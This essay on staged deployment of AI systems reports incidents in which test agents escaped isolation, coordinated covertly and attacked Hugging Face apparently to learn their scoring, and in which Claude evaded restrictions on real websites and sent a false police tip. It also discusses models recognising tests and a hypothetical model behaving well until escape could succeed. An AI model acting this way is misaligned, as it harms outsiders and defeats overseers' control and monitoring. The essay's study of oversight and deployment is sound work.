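In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing harmed people outside the company, although staged release is based on the assumption that a model is safest before the public can use it.

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a test of how well they could hack. It had not told them to attack Hugging Face, and it had tried to cut them off from the internet.

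The independent evaluator METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated were communicating with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the evaluation. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, yet its staff had to deal with the consequences.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. OpenAI had in effect decided how closely to watch the model by guessing at the abilities the test was supposed to measure. It would be safer to monitor every model in such a test as if it were more capable than expected.

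The first visible sign was an internal service that became unstable and stopped on 4 July. OpenAI began treating the failure as a security incident the next day. If the agents had put less strain on that service, the company might have taken longer to notice.

Other tests had affected outsiders. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

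Anthropic called the impact minimal, which seems fair for most of these incidents individually. In one case, Fortune reported, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. A believable tip could have wasted detectives' time or brought suspicion on an innocent person. The police objected that the incident took two months to be detected and reported. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

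That removes the most direct way an agent could affect outsiders, but it also makes the tests less realistic, because an agent that will book flights and fill in forms eventually has to deal with real websites. Companies can build copies of common sites for the early tests. When they need the real ones, they could ask a few website owners for permission, so that the people receiving a mistaken order or a false report would know where it came from.

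### OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and release

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages, each with different protections. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it can move to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
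| Staff use | Employees, for ordinary work | The model's own training, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | Customers and the public | The model's own training, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

In the research stage, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm, so it keeps the model off the internet. When employees start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before employees get access, the company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions. It also replays records of past programming work to see how the model behaves.

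Before release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, and outside organisations also test the most capable models. OpenAI also looks again at the alerts from when staff were using the model. If the evidence is insufficient, it may stop training or decide not to release the model.

Staff use is a sensible stage because employees know the model is new and can report problems directly, but they are a poor sample of the public. An engineer who uses the model to write code might never discover that it gives reckless advice to a lonely teenager. OpenAI would still need specific tests for that, as it did with GPT-4o.

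OpenAI has also changed how it stops a model. On 20 September 2026, a model in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

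OpenAI can now use a central control to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That alone would have made little difference in September, when most of the delay came before anybody stopped the job. More importantly, the system now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. An unnecessary stop wastes some of OpenAI's computing time, but that is less serious than the break-in at another company that can result from stopping too late.

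OpenAI's staff still carry out most of this oversight. An internal safety group can check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that rewards a model for good results. The company says it is still working towards full safety cases like those in aviation.

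OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI also publishes reports of unexpected behaviour by its models, and released the first six in September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, but if people disagree about publishing it, the internal safety group decides. Giving that decision to the outside assessors would make it harder for the company to keep an embarrassing failure private.

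### Should the strongest models stay inside the company?

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable models, according to an Axios report that Parekh (2026) summarises in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*. The debate covers whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train them at all.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that the public have access to the new model for at least 90 days during that period. He thinks this would help companies improve their models' behaviour step by step.

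This is a strong version of the case for iterative deployment, because it would stop a company from building on a model that only its own staff have tested. Millions of users would try things that employees never would. The rule would also apply to every company, so a cautious one would not fall behind its rivals by waiting.

But the rule would force a company to choose between releasing a model it considers dangerous and not using that model to build the next one. Ninety days of public use would be informative for a model that flatters people, and the company could withdraw it within a day or so. If a model can break into well-protected systems, though, attackers could use it to do so during the 90 days, and withdrawing it would not undo a break-in. It would be safer to spend the 90 days testing such a model with defenders whom an independent board had chosen, then let the outside assessors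 decide whether to release it to the public.

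## Why results from a small stage may not hold at full scale

Testing a model with a few chosen defenders, or on 1,600 welfare applications, shows how it works at that scale. Sometimes the result holds as use grows. Waymo's injury crash rate, for example, stayed roughly 80% below the human benchmark while its mileage increased 38-fold. But results from even a well-run small stage may not hold, because the first sites may be unusual, a different organisation may take over, or some effects may begin only once everybody uses the system.

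### The first sites are often the best ones

Some of the best evidence on this comes from trials aimed at reducing electricity use. The American company Opower mails households a report that compares their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to use less. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, analysed 111 randomised trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households.

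The reports cut electricity use by about 1.7% on average in the first ten trials and by about 1.26% in the next 101, so the later savings were about a quarter smaller. The early result had looked solid because those ten trials included more than 500,000 households in different parts of the country.

Allcott also tested whether an analyst could have predicted the drop by adjusting for differences between households, such as house size and electric heating. Forecasts from two standard methods were still 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high. The second was less accurate than the unadjusted average of the first ten trials. In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

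Power companies in richer, more environmentally minded areas tended to adopt the programme sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many companies also started with the customers who used the most electricity. Allcott points out that it is sensible to start where a programme is likely to do the most good, but that the early results then exaggerate what it will do elsewhere.

Medical trials have a similar problem, with more serious consequences. In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation on a diseased artery in the neck accepted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. The operation did well in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. Allcott cites research that found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been better for some patients. A hospital that volunteers to test an AI system probably also has better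 computers and more enthusiastic staff than most.

The obvious remedy is to choose sites at random from all the places that might eventually use the system, but it is hard to get those sites to agree. When researchers asked 200 American job training sites to take part in randomised trials, 16 eventually did. A national health service could avoid refusals by making participation a condition of funding.

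Even if a system works at all ten randomly chosen sites, it could still fail at about a quarter of the others. Organisers with a small budget should therefore pick some sites because they expect trouble there, such as a rural clinic with slow internet or, for robotaxis, a city with heavy snow. They can't estimate the national average from such sites, but they can quickly find the conditions in which the system fails.

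### When a different organisation takes over

A programme can also stop working because a different organisation is running it. In *Scaling Up What Works*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues studied a Kenyan programme that hired teachers on short-term contracts. Pupils' test scores rose in many different settings when a charity ran the programme, but did not rise when the government ran it.

Because the charity and the government were running two arms of the same experiment, this is much stronger evidence than a disappointing rollout some years after a successful pilot. Bold and colleagues attributed the gap to the government's trouble carrying out the programme and to political forces that its expansion triggered. Teachers with permanent jobs are unlikely to worry about a charity hiring a few teachers on short contracts, but they may well resist if a government does so nationwide.

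AI pilots often depend on help that later users won't get. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, engineers sped up the software and managers coached clinicians to use it. A health ministry that bought the same software for 2,000 clinics might give each one only a password and a manual.

To find out whether the system would help patients without the developer's team, the ministry could run it at a random half of the trial clinics, with the staff and budget it expects to have later, while the developer's team runs it at the rest. If patients benefit only where the developer's team runs it, the ministry will know it needs to pay for the team as well as the software.

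### Two chatbots in two societies

Microsoft released a chatbot called XiaoIce in China in 2014, and by 2016 about 40 million people were using it. In March 2016 the company released a similar chatbot, Tay, to Americans on Twitter and other apps. Tay learned from its conversations, and a group of users set out to teach it racist abuse and Holocaust denial. Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes one explanation from the journalist Peter Bright. Chinese censors delete forbidden messages and close the accounts of people who send them, so users are more careful about what they write. Nobody could have taught XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre, for example, because censors would have deleted the messages.

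This is plausible but unproven, and Bright offered it as an intuition. The two chatbots also differed in language and platform. Experienced chatbot designers blamed Microsoft for failing to anticipate the attack, which suggests the company could have prevented it even in a country without censorship.

Microsoft could learn little from XiaoIce's popularity about how Tay would fare. If none of 40 million users had encountered a given failure, the rule of three would put its rate below about 1 in 13 million users, but only among people who behave as XiaoIce's users did. Before entering a new country, a company should work out what restrained its users in the old one, and pay local people to attack the system. The company could also stop the system from learning from strangers until it has withstood those attacks.

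### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even if nothing else changes, wider use exposes rarer kinds of failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten every day.

Testers can learn more from a small test by asking the same question repeatedly. A language model's answers vary, so a model that refuses a dangerous request at first may grant it on the thousandth attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that many harmful answers that are rare in a "safe" model would still occur at the scale of real use.

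Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this variation to forecast failures that had not yet happened. For each test question, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, either by asking many times or by reading it from the model's own calculations. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rose as they included more questions.

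The growth follows a pattern that is easiest to see when the probabilities are powers of ten. With each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the exponent shrinks by about the same proportion. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third each time:

| Questions | Probability of harm from the most dangerous one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6, or 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
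| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If p is the probability for the most dangerous of n questions, the score −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with ln n. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in their test and extended it to larger n.

Researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were that close. Overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it, and the method underestimated it only 34% of the time.

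A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean a true rate of 1 in 100. But counting harmful answers is often much less informative. If 900 questions produce none, we can conclude from the rule of three only that the rate is probably below 1 in 300. The count would be the same whether the model never came close to a harmful answer or nearly gave several.

The forecasts assume that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask later. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the mix of questions changes, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their questions to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the forecast will tend to be too low if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked. Results from the first ten Opower sites have the same weakness. Real conversations from the latest stage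 should therefore give better forecasts than questions that researchers invent.

Another method searches for rare behaviour in steps. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, and look for similar prompts that produce worse. If each step keeps the worst tenth, four steps reach behaviour that only 1 prompt in 10,000 produces. They needed as few as 200 attempts to estimate how often models wrote extremely long answers. However, their prompts come from an artificial mixture, so the results help compare models but don't predict how often customers will meet the problem.

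### When everyone uses the same tool

Some benefits shrink as more people receive them. Suppose an employer gets 100 equally good applications and interviews ten people. An AI tool improves an applicant's writing, making them 1.5 times as likely to get an interview as someone who doesn't use it.

| Applicants using the tool | Chance of an interview with it | Chance without it | Total interviews |
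|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | About 15% | Just under 10% | 10 |
| 50 | 12% | 8% | 10 |
| 100 | 10% | | 10 |

A trial on 1% of applicants would correctly show that the tool helps the people who use it. But their gain comes from the other 99%, each of whom loses too little to notice. Once everyone has the tool, their chances are the same as before, and they may also be paying for a subscription. A trial on half the applicants wouldn't reveal this problem either, because users would still do 50% better than non-users.

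Real job markets show parts of this pattern. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) reports an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online platform. Those offered software to correct their writing were hired more often. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines a whole market after another platform, Freelancer.com, gave many of its paying members an AI tool for writing cover letters in April 2023.

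Using the tool raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about half, from a baseline of 7%. That estimate is uncertain, and the effect of access to the tool tapered off after two months. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply weakened by 51%, and employers relied somewhat more on workers' past reviews, which newcomers don't have. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring.

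The total number of hires could have risen, because employers on the platform sometimes leave a job unfilled, and better letters might have persuaded them to hire somebody. The example in the table is therefore a worst case for tools that help people compete. It does not apply to a tool that helps a doctor recognise pneumonia, since diagnosing one patient correctly does not make a correct diagnosis less likely for another.

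Widespread use can also do harm that a small trial would miss. Before AI, a carefully tailored application letter showed that an applicant was capable and had made an effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, simulated what would happen on Freelancer.com if letters no longer revealed anything about ability. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation covers the extreme case and uses data from before AI writing tools spread, but a trial on 1% of applicants could not have detected even a mild version of this effect.

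### Randomising whole towns

To detect how one person's use of the tool affects others, researchers have to compare whole markets. They could offer the tool to every jobseeker in ten randomly chosen towns and to nobody in ten others, then compare how many people in each group find work. If the tool only moves jobs from one applicant to another, the totals will be the same. They could also offer it to a quarter of jobseekers in some towns and three quarters in others, to see whether people without it do worse as more of their rivals get it.

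This design needs far more people. Residents of one town share the same employers and the same local economy, so a second person from that town adds less information than a person from somewhere new. For towns of equal size, statisticians allow for this with the formula

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of people, m is the number in each town and ρ measures how alike people in the same town are. With 20 towns, 500 people in each and a ρ of only 0.02, the 10,000 participants give about as much information as 911 independent people. Even a million people per town would not raise that figure above 1,000. Adding towns helps much more than adding people.

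### One model, one set of mistakes

A similar problem arises when many institutions rely on one model. Suppose a good applicant applies to three employers, each of which wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three reject her is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If all three use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the probability is 1 in 20.

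A trial at any one employer would find a 5% error rate whether the employers' models wrongly reject the same people or different ones. To tell the difference, a regulator would have to pool records from several employers and count the people all of them rejected. Employers could reduce the risk of shared mistakes by using different models, or by having a person read a random share of the rejected applications. Shared mistakes can also happen all at once, as when Waymo's cars stopped at San Francisco's dark traffic lights.

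### Slow effects and rollouts in random order

Doctors in a six-month pilot learned medicine without AI, so they may notice when it is wrong. Later doctors may have used it since medical school and be less likely to notice its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) notes early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. If that happens, the pilot would overstate how safe the same system is ten years later.

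Losing a skill matters when staff have to catch the AI's mistakes or work without it during a power cut. It matters less when few people need the skill, as with long division by hand. A hospital can measure the loss by asking doctors to handle some practice cases without the AI every few months, but it also needs to compare their results with those of similar doctors who never had the AI.

A stepped rollout preserves a comparison group for a while. A health service that wants an AI system in 20 hospitals could randomly divide them into four groups of five and start a new group every six months. Until the last group starts, it can compare the hospitals that have the system with those still waiting. If a bad winter raises death rates in both groups, evaluators are less likely to mistake the increase for an effect of the AI.

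By the time the last group is due to start, the first has used the system for 18 months. If its doctors have become noticeably worse at working alone, the health service can still decide not to introduce the system at the last five hospitals. Random order also prevents the keenest hospitals from going first. Opower's early results would have been more representative if its rollout order had been random. And because every hospital expects to get the system eventually, managers may accept this design more readily than a trial in which half the hospitals never get it.

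The comparison ends when the last group starts using the software, so it would still miss a harm that takes five years to appear. The health service could keep a few hospitals waiting longer if early results are uncertain. It also has to record which version each group used, or it may credit experience for an improvement that came from an update.

### Attackers and models that adapt

Attackers have less to gain from a small trial. If developing an attack costs $50,000 and a criminal can steal $10 from each user, attacking a pilot with 1,000 users would lose the criminal $40,000, while attacking a million users would make a profit of almost $10 million. So we should expect no attacks on the pilot whether or not the system is secure. A company can get better evidence by offering a reward for successful attacks during the pilot, large enough to attract people who would otherwise wait for the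 full release.

AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 76% and 89% on a measure equivalent to picking out the test when shown one record of each kind, where guessing would score 50%. The newest model from each of the three big American companies scored highest among that company's models. The top score on a 2025 benchmark was 83%, though that benchmark used different records and questions.

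It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results. In one study, adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on models that anyone can download, the same kind of change had at most a small effect on the answers.

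A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it thinks somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers should limit their claims to the conditions of the test. For example, if a model is honest in an obvious test, developers should claim only that it is honest in obvious tests.

A small stage with real users is better than a laboratory in this respect because the conversations are real, so there is much less for a model to recognise as a sign of testing. But organisers can spoil that advantage by adding special instructions for the pilot that a model could learn to associate with being watched. They should give the model the same instructions and tools it will have at full scale.

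Developers should also keep measuring after release. Williams and colleagues set out a procedure in which a developer fixes its forecasts and methods of measurement before release, then applies the same methods to real conversations afterwards. The developer checks whether any new kind of misbehaviour has appeared, whether each known kind has become more or less common, and how far off the predicted rates were. The researchers' own test on GPT-5.4 departed slightly from this procedure because the forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release, but they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real results. The comparison still showed that they had badly underestimated how often the model used its browser as a calculator. A developer can do this only while the model runs on its own servers, so it would not have worked for GPT-2.

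### When the first failure is too serious to learn from

All these remedies depend on an organisation being able to see a failure, fix the cause and carry on. A developer can do this after a chatbot flatters people for a weekend, by restoring the old version. But if an AI system helps someone release a deadly virus, fixing the system afterwards won't reverse the deaths.

A small stage limits how many people use a system, but one user may be able to harm millions. If such a disaster happens once in 10 million uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has about a 0.1% chance of causing one. The other 99.9% of the time, the trial will pass without a disaster and the organisers will learn very little about the risk.

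Defenders of staged deployment reply that large failures usually have smaller precursors. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents did limited damage, but it exposed inadequate isolation and monitoring at OpenAI before a more capable model could exploit the same weaknesses. The method from Jones and colleagues gives a more systematic warning. If the probability of a harmful answer to the most dangerous question rises from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000, the developer can act before the model has given that answer to a user. The researchers suggest tracking this probability continuously after release.

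This reply is convincing for failures that grow gradually, but some may appear suddenly. A model that wanted to escape human control, and understood that a failed attempt would get it shut down, would have a reason to behave perfectly until it expected to succeed. Until then, its record would look the same as a safe model's. People can also ignore the warnings they do get. Four years before Merck withdrew rofecoxib, the VIGOR trial showed extra heart attacks among patients taking the drug, but experts found a reassuring explanation.

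Waiting for proof is therefore a bad policy for the worst risks, though acting without it can also do harm. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. In 2025 several AI companies added extra safeguards to new models without waiting for proof, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The safeguards probably blocked some legitimate biologists' questions, but the companies can correct that mistake later.

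Organisers of a staged trial can limit what the system can do, as well as who can use it. A bank testing an AI agent might let it make payments of up to $100, and keep that limit when it expands the trial from 1,000 customers to a million. The bank would raise the limit only after separate tests, and would decide beforehand which near misses should make it stop the trial. If the agent made a bad payment, it would cost somebody at most $100, and the bank could learn from the mistake before raising the limit.
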